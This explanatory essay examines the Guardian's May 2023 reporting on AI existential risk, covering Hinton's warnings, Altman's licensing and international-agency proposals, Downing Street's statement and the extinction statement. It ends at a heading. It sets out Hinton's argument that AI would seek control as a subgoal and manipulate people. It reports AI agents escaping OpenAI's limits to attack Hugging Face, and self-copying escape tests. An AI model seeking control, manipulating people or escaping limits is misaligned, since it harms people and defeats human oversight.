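# The Guardian's coverage of AI risk in May 2023

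## What did Geoffrey Hinton warn of when he left Google?

In May 2023 the Guardian, a British newspaper, reported four events that made ordinary news of the unfamiliar idea that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind AI, left Google and began to warn about the technology. Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, testified before the US Senate and then visited London. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of three AI companies. At the end of the month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement about extinction. This kind of danger is usually called existential risk, meaning a risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose control over its future.

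The boom in public interest had begun six months earlier, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, because of "profound risks to society and humanity". More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed it early on, according to Metz's (2023) *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*. In May, Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* put the count above 27,000. Some signatories were worried about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable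 than people at nearly every intellectual task, and others about nearer-term risks.

Hinton did not sign. He was 75, a cognitive psychologist and computer scientist who had taken up neural networks as a graduate student in Edinburgh in 1972, when few researchers believed in them. A neural network is a mathematical system that learns skills from data by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. In the 1980s he left a post in the United States for Canada because, he said, he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. In 2012 he and two students in Toronto, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built a network that learned to recognise common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton worked at Google for the next decade. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, and later shared the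 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics (Callaway, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton*).

### The resignation

The New York Times broke the news on 1 May. Its reporter, Cade Metz, had interviewed Hinton at his home in Toronto the week before. Hinton's immediate worry was that false photos, videos and text would fill the internet until people could no longer tell what was true. He then worried that AI would take jobs. "Down the road", he feared it could threaten humanity, because AI systems pick up unexpected behaviour from their data and people let them write and run their own code.

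The Guardian's first story, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton quits Google*, by Josh Taylor and Alex Hern, followed on 2 May. The rest of its headline mentioned only the dangers of misinformation, and its opening sentence listed misinformation, jobs and "existential risk", in that order. This was a fair summary of Hinton's most immediate concerns, but a poorer guide to what had changed in his thinking. He had worried about propaganda and autonomous weapons for years, and The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead* describes those older worries as being about uses of AI rather than its fundamentals. He had concluded only in the past year that the machines might be a better kind of intelligence than ours, and the Guardian's headline left this out. The story also reported that Hinton had quit "this week", although he had given Google notice in April.

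Hinton publicly corrected the press on only one point, his motives. In a tweet of 1 May, reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he objected that Metz had implied he left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". The correction is narrower than it looks, because Metz's article does say that Hinton quit to speak freely about the risks. The implication probably came from two other passages, one placing him in a "growing chorus of critics" of the companies, the other reporting that he did not want to criticise Google or its rivals until he had resigned. Taylor and Hern kept to Hinton's version.

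A few days later, he gave Hern a fuller account of his three reasons for leaving. He was 75 and "not as good at the technical stuff" as he had been. He thought that anyone on a company's payroll censors himself. He also had good things to say about Google, which people would believe more readily from an outsider. His complaint was about competition. Google had made the main breakthroughs and kept them from the public, he said, but once a rival released a similar product, Google had no choice in a capitalist system but to do the same.

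Hern's next story, on 4 May, ran under the headline *Bernie Sanders, Elon Musk and White House seeking my help, says 'godfather of AI'*. In the long interview, Hinton said only that Sanders, Musk and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, "want to talk to me", as did the White House, and that he was putting them all off until he had more time. He also told Hern that he was "not a policy guy". Hern reported that Hinton was turning down a media request every two minutes but made an exception for the Guardian because he had read it for 60 years, having switched from the Daily Worker, a communist newspaper.

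### Why Hinton thought machines might win

Hern's long interview with Hinton appeared on 5 May, under a headline that drew on Hinton's remark that "we've discovered the secret of immortality", but not for humans. It is the most careful piece the Guardian ran on Hinton that month, because it explains his reasoning as well as reporting his alarm. Technology Times, a Pakistani outlet, later republished it.

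Hinton's reasoning drew on fifty years of building computer models to understand how brains learn. He had come to suspect that the brain cannot use the models' learning method, and that their method may be better than the brain's. A brain uses little power, about 30 watts even when thinking hard. But every brain is wired differently, so one person cannot pass on what they have learned by copying their connections into another person's brain. The other person has to watch, listen and imitate, which Hinton called "very inefficient". Brown reported that at a conference on 3 May, Hinton gave the example of teaching someone quantum mechanics, "a long, painful process".

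Digital models don't have this limitation. Two copies of the same model have exactly the same structure, so the numbers that encode what one copy has learned will work in the other. Hinton told the BBC, as quoted in Fortune (2023), that it is as if 10,000 people studied separately, and whenever one of them learned something, all the others knew it. The knowledge also outlives any particular machine, since the same numbers can be used on new hardware, and this is the immortality mentioned in the headline.

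This part of the argument is sound, except that "instantly" describes training better than it described the chatbots of 2023. Copies do pool what they learn during training, when thousands of processors work through different batches of text and software combines the adjustments. But the chatbots did not keep learning in this way from their conversations with the public. Their developers fixed the settings when training ended, and every copy used those settings until the next update.

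Sharing explains how a model can come to know more than any person, and Hinton pointed out that the models manage this with far fewer connections than a brain has. Knowing more is not the same as thinking better, so he relied on what the models could do to argue that digital intelligence is the better kind. He said GPT-4 was starting to show common-sense reasoning, and he told The Spectator that he had changed his mind when PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny. He hedged his claim, telling Hern that digital intelligence was "probably much better" and Metz that the systems were still inferior to the brain in some ways.

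Researchers commonly objected that artificial networks need vastly more data and energy than a person to learn anything. WCCB Charlotte's *4 Dangers That Most Worry AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton* reports his answer that, once trained, a system like GPT-4 learns new things very quickly, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new finding faster than a school student could. This only partly addresses the objection, because the physicist's education took far less data than GPT-4's training, so the brain is still the more efficient learner. But efficiency hardly matters to the danger if a company is willing to pay for the electricity, since the danger depends on what the trained model can do.

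On control, Hinton told Hern that he knew of no examples of more intelligent things being controlled by less intelligent ones. That claim is too broad, since patients direct surgeons, and shareholders direct firms full of people cleverer than themselves. These arrangements hold because the gap in ability is small and both sides live under the same laws. Hinton also compared the gap between a future AI and us to the gap between us and a frog, which is large enough that these examples no longer apply. But he assumes the gap will become that wide, and this doesn't follow from the fact that copies of an AI can share knowledge. People also choose what an AI is trained to do, whereas frogs had no hand in making us. The question is then whether training can reliably give a system the aims its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. Hinton's view in May 2023 was that this "seems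 very hard".

Hinton's point about manipulation addresses a different doubt, about how a program without a body could hurt anyone. He said such a system will have read every book ever written on how to manipulate people. If it could get people to act for it, it would not need a body. He told his conference audience that a good manipulator can "invade a building in Washington without ever going there yourself", apparently a reference to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Reading about manipulation does not make a system good at it, but the argument requires only modest skill, since people already talk one another into violence from a distance.

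The Guardian interview doesn't explain why a machine with these powers would turn them on people. Hinton gave a reason at the conference. He argued that a system that can set its own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards its goal, will soon find that gaining control is "a very good subgoal", since control helps with almost any other aim. The system needs no malice or survival instinct to reach this conclusion. Without this step, the argument shows that a superior machine would be able to take over, but gives no reason to think it might try.

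It is also the step his critics attack. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* noted that week that LeCun and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, did "not quite agree". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has long held that intelligence does not bring with it a wish to dominate, which he says evolution gave to social animals like humans. Hinton's argument about subgoals is a reply to this, because subgoals make control useful even to a system without that wish. LeCun also answers that engineers write the objectives and can build limits into them. The two men therefore differ over the engineering question of how dependable those limits would be in a system cleverer than its designers, which nobody had available to test in 2023. Bengio moved towards Hinton's side, and both signed the extinction statement at the end of the month.

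### Twenty years and a coin toss

Hinton used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. He told Hern that they would arrive in five to 20 years, but that he "wouldn't rule out a year or two", or 100 years. One of the Guardian's stories that week turned this into a warning that civilisation could end within 20 years, which left out his uncertainty and changed the event he was predicting. His range was for the arrival of machines that can outthink us, and he put no date on the disaster that might follow. Counted from 2023, the five-to-20-year range runs from 2028 to 2043, so it has not yet begun.

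The odds went through a similar change. Hern writes in the interview that Hinton believes the right way to think about the chance of disaster is "closer to a simple coin toss than we might like". This is Hern's paraphrase, and it is hard to say what it commits Hinton to. Many readers will have taken it to mean 50%, but it could also describe a risk of one in five.

Hinton gave one concrete reason he might be wrong. Language models had by then consumed more or less all the documents on the web, and he thought it possible that they "won't be able to go much further" without people's private data. Of the doubts he raised in the interview, this one would have done most to make his warning look premature if it had proved correct. Models have since gone much further, as developers found other material to train on, including problems whose answers a computer can check. By November 2026, according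 to *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), Hinton thought AI systems were close to developing their own successors without human help.

### Hinton's views since

Hinton later settled on a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, said the number was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton told the Guardian in October that he was not predicting anything specific, and that you would not get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

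Huang is right that no calculation stands behind the figure. The week after Hinton's reply, Alpañés (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, had him saying in its headline that he was no doomer and put the chance of destruction at 1%. A month after that, he told Kennedy that the chance was "significant". Numbers that change this much are a way of expressing seriousness, not evidence of a trend. The bus analogy still holds at 1%, since few people would board at that risk either. But it is weak because a passenger loses little by waiting for the next bus, while giving up AI means giving up its benefits in medicine, as Hinton conceded in 2023, and works only if every company and country gives it up too.

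Hinton's account of the mechanism has hardly changed. He repeated the argument about subgoals in September 2026, the month he addressed a briefing for US senators (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He also thinks part of the warning has already been confirmed. He told the Guardian that the idea of rogue agents learning to communicate with one another used to sound like science fiction, "and it's all happened". The newspaper set that remark beside an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that had escaped OpenAI's limits. The incident is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of a system, but much weaker evidence about whether humanity could lose control permanently.

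His ideas about a remedy have changed more. In May 2023 he had none, and told his conference audience that he wished he had "a nice, simple solution". He thought that halting development might be rational but that it was naive to expect a halt, and he told Metz that global regulation might prove impossible because nobody can see who is developing AI in secret. In August 2025, at a conference in Las Vegas, he proposed that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He said a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. This is an exception to what he had told Hern two years earlier, and he has since based his hopes on it. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reported him saying in October that people are finished unless machines learn to "care about us". His proposal still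 leaves the alignment problem of how to train such care into a machine and check that it is there.

He has also become more willing to sign public statements. On 13 October 2026 he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists who want a new international organisation to decide how securely developers must contain AI models with hacking abilities, and to keep a record of the times containment fails. Kennedy places him firmly among those who want to slow development, and he told her he was unconvinced by the argument for pressing on in case China gets there first.

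The Guardian interviewed Hinton again at the start of November. In *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, Booth (2026) reports him saying that humans might turn out to have been better off never developing AI, which goes further than the partial regret he expressed in 2023. Hinton also warned that AI might cause a major incident in 2026 or 2027, perhaps by temporarily knocking out power or financial systems. Such an incident would be far smaller than extinction, and anyone will be able to check by the end of 2027 whether it has happened.

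## What regulation did Sam Altman ask for in Washington and London?

On 16 May 2023, two weeks after the news of Hinton's resignation, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider requiring companies to get a licence to build or release AI models above a set level of capability. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University well known for criticising chatbots as unreliable. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

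### How a licence would work

Altman asked for less in his written testimony than he did at the hearing. In the written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he suggested "licensing or registration requirements" for the most capable models. A licensing authority can refuse permission, whereas registration only lets a government know that a model exists. He did not mention a new agency in writing. Marcus and Senator Lindsey Graham raised that idea at the hearing, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), and Altman said OpenAI would be "enthusiastic" about it.

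Altman gave his most detailed plan when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. A new agency would license any project above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. Each model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a check on whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Outside experts would then audit the model against those standards, so that the public would not have to rely on the company or the agency alone.

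It is hard to decide which models should need a licence. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used in training, though the figure would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and gave two examples off the cuff: helping to create new biological agents, and persuading or manipulating people. Capabilities are a better guide to danger than computing power, which is only a rough one, but nobody can test them until the model exists, which is too late for a licence to build it. A regulator can measure computing power before training starts, so a workable law would probably use it to decide who needs permission to train a model, and use capability tests to decide who may release one.

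Altman also assured Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as people at most mental tasks, and not for what models could do at the time. His example of persuasion is hard to reconcile with this, because Marcus had already cited an unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If the ability to persuade is grounds for licensing, GPT-4 may already have needed a licence.

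Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, but not for the technology itself. She told Graham that no new agency was needed, although she later softened this when Cory Booker questioned her. Hirono objected that the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator cannot easily sort models by use. This is a good argument for testing the model itself, as Altman proposed. Marcus went further than Altman and wanted a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before a company released anything to 100 million people. That review would have covered products like ChatGPT, while Altman's licence was for future models.

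Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, also asked about the open letter calling for a six-month pause, which Marcus had signed. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He thought a fixed-length pause was the wrong approach because nobody had said what should happen when it ended, and preferred tests that a model must pass.

### The worst fear

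Strict licensing makes sense only if future models could do enormous harm, and Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, gave Altman a chance to say how much. He read out an old sentence in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, said that this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

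Altman said he expected AI to have a significant impact on jobs but to lead to better work in the end, and he described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus later said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He added that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

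Altman did not mention extinction then or later in the hearing, although he signed the extinction statement two weeks afterwards. Marcus later told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was obvious to someone sitting next to him. This carries some weight from a critic, but it is evidence about Altman's feelings and is of little help in judging his proposals.

Johana Bhuiyan's Guardian story on the hearing, *OpenAI CEO calls for laws to mitigate ‘risks of increasingly powerful’ AI*, led with the request for regulation and left the worst fear out of its headline and opening. The headline quotes Altman's spoken statement accurately. The first sentence presents "regulation of AI is essential" as something he said at the hearing, but those words come from his written testimony and do not appear in the transcript. This slip is harmless, since he said much the same aloud. More seriously,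 the opening mentions only "guardrails" and omits licensing, his most concrete request.

### An atomic agency for AI

Altman also told the senators that rules would need to apply globally. He cited as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Six days later, he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever developed the idea in a short OpenAI note, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought AI could conceivably outdo experts in most fields within ten years and produce as much as one of today's largest companies.

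The three men wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers were meeting safety standards. It could restrict how widely a company deployed a system and set the level of security around it. Inspectors could track the use of computing power and electricity to see who was training which systems. Companies might follow such rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enforce them. The authority would concentrate on existential risk and let each country decide matters such as what an AI may say.

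They also briefly suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. This was the most radical idea in the note and went well beyond anything Altman had proposed to the Senate.

The comparison with the IAEA suits the training of AI models better than it suits finished models. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which inspectors could look for much as they look for uranium plants. But a finished model is a set of computer files, and inspectors would find nothing missing if a thief copied them. The new authority would also need more power than the IAEA, which can report a government to the UN Security Council but cannot close a reactor.

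Altman and his co-founders wanted to exempt systems below the threshold from the regulation. They judged the risks of existing systems "commensurate with other Internet technologies" and warned that applying similar standards to them would water down the effort.

Later accounts disagree about when the note appeared. OpenAI's page and Quartz both date it 22 May. Fortune (2023) covered it on 23 May, and Alex Hern's Guardian story, *OpenAI leaders call for regulation to prevent AI destroying humanity*, followed on 24 May, so some writers have probably mistaken the date of the coverage for that of the note. Hern's headline is blunter than the note, but fair, since the note uses the phrase "existential risk". He led with the proposed watchdog, so readers learned at once what kind of regulation OpenAI wanted.

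### Altman in London

Hern met Altman in London that week, but the Guardian did not publish the interview until June. In a passage reproduced by the blog Comezinhas (2023), Hern wrote that the proposed body might eventually "restrict certain approaches altogether". This goes further than the note, which listed restrictions on deployment and security and a possible limit on the pace of progress, but no ban on particular methods.

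The interview also describes a conversation between Altman and Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student of existential risk who was protesting against him. The protesters' signs called on Altman to "stop the AGI suicide race". Altman did not convince Futerman, but told Hern that it was good to have such conversations. The exchange probably took place on 23 May, the day before Altman's better-known appearance at University College London (UCL). Hern writes that he met Altman one day after the note, and Business Insider reports that the student debate took place at an event for an Oxford business society. That event was held at a London hotel on 23 May, according to VC Cafe's *Impressions from Sam Altman’s talk in London* (2023).

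Futerman joined the protest at UCL the next day. He said that maybe Altman was "selling a grift" and that he hoped so (Vincent, 2023, *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*). His hope makes sense, because Altman would be less dangerous if he were exaggerating what he is building.

Kahn (2023) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* that about half a dozen protesters stood beside a queue for a 985-seat hall. Alistair Stewart, a UCL graduate student who helped organise the protest, wanted developers to stop building systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved the alignment problem. He worried about jobs, bias and misinformation as well as extinction, and saw no need to choose between these concerns.

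Altman said that the largest systems, those that might lead to superintelligence, should be treated at least as seriously as nuclear material. He also said it would be "a real shame" to stop open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, though he accepted that users could remove its safeguards. These positions are compatible only if open-source models stay well below the level at which AI becomes dangerous.

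Altman had also changed his mind about how superintelligence might arrive. He used to imagine one extremely capable system, which he thought would be very dangerous. He now expected billions or trillions of copies of AI tools to help people make discoveries, and superintelligence to emerge partly from that new science. Kahn found this more optimistic than some of Altman's earlier remarks. But this scenario creates a problem for Altman's proposal, because a licence applies to a particular model, and superintelligence could emerge this way without any single model reaching the threshold for one.

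### The threat to leave Europe

At UCL, Altman also discussed the AI Act, which the European Union was then drafting. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating", because there were technical limits to what was possible (ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*). He told Reuters that the draft amounted to overregulation and that he had heard it would be "pulled back".

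Perrigo reported the remark the same day in *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (2023), and European politicians took it as a threat. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that the rules "cannot be bargained". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said lawmakers would not be "blackmailed". On 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI "of course" had no plans to leave (DW, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*, 2023).

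The Decoder (2023) thought that Altman had only stated the obvious, since a company that cannot obey a law must leave the place where it applies. That is true of his exact words, but it was reasonable to hear pressure in them because he had just called the draft law excessive while politicians were still negotiating it. His tweet withdrew the prospect of leaving but not his objection to the draft.

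### Did the requests serve OpenAI?

Critics suspected OpenAI was asking for rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. Marcus told the hearing that an agency might impose burdens that "only the big players" could bear. He called this regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body meant to supervise it. Hawley thought most agencies ended up captured, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead.

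Altman answered that the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, leaving start-ups, researchers and open-source projects room to work. A high threshold would protect most small companies, but a newcomer would need a licence just as it was about to catch up with OpenAI. Altman also told Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier had some benefits, since there would be fewer to watch. That may be right about safety, but it is also a convenient view for OpenAI, which is one of those companies.

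Critics also complained that Altman wanted strict rules for future systems so that governments would regulate the products OpenAI was already selling more lightly. The best evidence came in June from *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which reported on documents showing that OpenAI had pressed EU officials to weaken the AI Act while publicly calling for stronger safeguards. OpenAI did not want the law to treat general-purpose systems like its own as inherently high-risk, and the draft that EU legislators approved did not do so. International Business Times reported that Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights had told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s lobbying efforts* also concluded that the lobbying had succeeded, but Microsoft and Google had made the same argument, so the outcome cannot be credited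 to OpenAI alone.

Altman's defenders can reply that he was consistent. He told the Senate that existing models did not need licences, and OpenAI told Brussels that they were not inherently high-risk. His concern also came before his commercial interest. The sentence that Blumenthal read out appeared on Altman's blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, and Altman called on governments to regulate superhuman AI the following month. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, but this is a weaker defence, because a chief executive can want his company to win without owning any of it.

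### What Altman did later

OpenAI's later conduct is a better test of these explanations. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill spared small developers, much as Altman had wanted, but OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and argued before the Commerce Committee against rules that would slow American companies down. He said that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the country's lead, though this requirement is very close to the licence he had recommended two years earlier. In 2023 he had also warned that a badly run agency might let China catch up, but he thought then that an agency was worth the risk.

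This reversal counts against the theory that OpenAI wanted licences to shut out competitors, since a company with that plan would have kept asking for them. It fits the complaint about delay much better, because OpenAI supported strict rules while they were hypothetical and resisted them once legislators had a text to vote on. Politics may explain part of the change, as the Trump administration favoured deregulation and OpenAI wanted its help to build data centres.

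In December 2023 OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework*, a set of internal rules under which staff test new models for dangerous capabilities and a Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. The April 2025 version tracks biological and cybersecurity risks, among others, but no longer tracks persuasion, one of the two examples Altman had given Ossoff. These checks resemble the tests he described to Kennedy in 2023, except that OpenAI runs them itself.

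A company can rewrite its own rules, so they are weak evidence of whether Altman would accept the outside control he asked for in 2023. If he backed a specific bill that let an outside agency refuse OpenAI a licence, that would be stronger evidence.

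## How did Downing Street and the extinction statement bring existential risk into politics?

Until May 2023 the British government had talked about AI mainly as a source of economic growth. On 24 May, Altman and the heads of two rival companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, met Rishi Sunak. The Guardian reported the next day that No 10, the prime minister's office, had acknowledged existential risk for the first time. On 30 May all three executives signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction.

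### British policy before the meeting

The UK Government had published its plans for regulating AI in March, in a white paper, a document setting out proposed policy. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) listed five broad principles, including fairness and accountability, and asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The equality and data protection regulators, for example, might issue joint guidance on recruitment software that could discriminate against some applicants. Ministers planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. They wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, so a company would not need permission to release a more powerful model. This was close to the opposite of the licensing that Altman recommended to the Senate.

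Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor, was even keener on growth. City A.M.'s *Jeremy Hunt throws out concerns over job losses* reports that he told a Politico event in London that Britain needed to "win the race" in AI. Finextra's *Jeremy Hunt dismisses AI warnings and insists UK leads the AI race* also quotes him as saying that Britain should then be "super smart about the way we regulate it". He wanted rules, but only after winning, which is the wrong order if the race itself creates the danger.

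The government had already mentioned existential risk in the white paper, which proposed a central team to monitor AI risks that no single regulator covered. The team would also watch for "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. On 18 April the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ briefed the Cabinet on AI, and journalists asked whether ministers had considered a threat to humanity's existence. According to McGrath (2023), in *GCHQ chief warns ministers at Cabinet meeting of AI risks*, Sunak's spokesman replied that the government was "well aware of the potential risks posed by artificial general intelligence".

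Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, thought this awareness had changed nothing. He told The Times in May that ministers still favoured light-touch regulation although civil servants had warned them of an existential threat, as LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023) reports. He also criticised the British approach at a Guardian Live event that month. If he was right about the civil servants, ministers knew about the risk without newspaper coverage and had judged that it did not yet justify a law.

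### What No 10 acknowledged

Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Afterwards they said in a joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), that they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

The statement contained few commitments. The executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million to develop Britain's capability in large AI models. They discussed voluntary safety measures their companies were considering, but did not promise to adopt any. Sunak said regulation would need to keep pace with the technology, then defended the white paper as an "agile response" and did not offer a new law.

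Alex Hern and Kiran Stacey reported the meeting for the Guardian on 25 May under the headline *No 10 acknowledges ‘existential’ risk of AI for first time*. "Discusses" would have been the accurate verb, because "acknowledges" implies that the government accepted that the risk exists. The joint statement shows only that the subject came up, and it does not quote Sunak as believing that AI could end human life. The headline still has some basis, since a government that thought the idea absurd would hardly have put the phrase in an official statement.

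"For first time" is harder to defend. In April, the No 10 spokesman had answered a question about exactly this threat, though he avoided the word "existential". The white paper, published under a minister's name, did use the word. Boris Johnson had raised the idea as prime minister in 2019, when he asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, note that no immediate action followed. May 2023 was probably the first time the word appeared in a statement from No 10 itself, which was worth reporting, though it reflected a change in wording more than in belief.

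Sunak made his own view clearer on 12 June, when someone asked him at London Tech Week whether he believed there was an existential risk. He first mentioned jobs and misuse by "bad actors". He then said that systems that can do things their creators did not expect led to "very significant risks that some would call existential", which he called "obviously concerning" (Hughes (2023), in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*). He took the worry seriously but attributed the word "existential" to others. Hassabis, who had signed the extinction statement two weeks before, was sitting beside him, which would have made a denial awkward.

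The Guardian's next story, by Stacey and Rowena Mason, appeared on 26 May under the headline *Rishi Sunak races to tighten rules for AI amid fears of existential risk*. It relied partly on unnamed government sources, who described a prime minister increasingly worried about AI. The reporters contrasted this with Hunt's wish to "win the race" but left out his remark about regulation, which makes the contrast look sharper. Readers had no way to judge the sources' motives. Officials had a reason to present Sunak as quick to act, because industry figures were already calling the white paper out of date. The sources were right that he wanted an international role for Britain. In June he announced a global summit on AI safety, but he never tightened the rules on AI companies.

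### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published the 22-word extinction statement on 30 May. The signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a priority for the whole world, alongside other dangers to entire societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short so that people who disagreed about the details could still sign. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. In the preamble, the organisers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took these dangers seriously. Common knowledge means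 that each expert knows the others are worried and also knows that the others know this, so nobody has to fear being the only one to speak.

The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Hinton, and it then spread to the large AI companies, where some employees signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, the launch post on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that new names were not appearing, and a helper replied that a team was checking them as fast as it could.

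More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of publication. They included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, the three chief executives who had met Sunak, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, as did the environmentalist Bill McKibben and a former president of Estonia, Kersti Kaljulaid. Neither Yann LeCun nor any of Meta's leaders signed, which the organisers pointed out in their press release. The list is good evidence that concern about extinction had reached the top of the field, but not of what share of researchers agreed, because nobody counted the people who saw the statement and declined to sign.

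The signatories gave no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign. They also did not explain how AI might kill everyone. One signatory might have had in mind terrorists using AI to design a virus, and another a system that escapes human control, although these dangers call for different precautions. "Extinction" is also narrower than existential risk, since people could survive but permanently lose control of their future.

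The signatories asked governments to give AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war, but did not claim that it was equally likely to cause a disaster. The centre blurred this distinction in the headline of its press release, which put the risk of extinction from AI "on scale with nuclear war". A commenter on LessWrong objected to the comparison because, they argued, nuclear war could not cause extinction and so did not belong in the same class.

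The statement also contains no policy. This is its main difference from the open letter of March 2023, which asked developers to pause for six months. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the lack of policy was a large part of the statement's appeal to executives like Altman, because it made their technology sound powerful and left their options open. Hendrycks hoped that policies would come later. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, suggested that a single sentence may have been all that such a varied group could agree on. Both explanations are plausible and compatible. A text that executives can sign without committing to anything is weak evidence of what they would give up for safety. It still had some value, because it put their names to a fear that their companies' marketing might otherwise have played down.

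Within two days, the security expert Bruce Schneier regretted signing the extinction statement. He thought catastrophic risks from AI and robots deserved attention, but he expected new dangers to become apparent long before machines were capable of the worst. He concluded in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (Schneier, 2023) that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". According to a commenter on LessWrong, he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and paid less attention to the word "extinction". If a careful reader could miss the most important word in a 22-word sentence, the number of signatures is weaker evidence of what the signatories believed than it seems.

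### How the newspapers reported it

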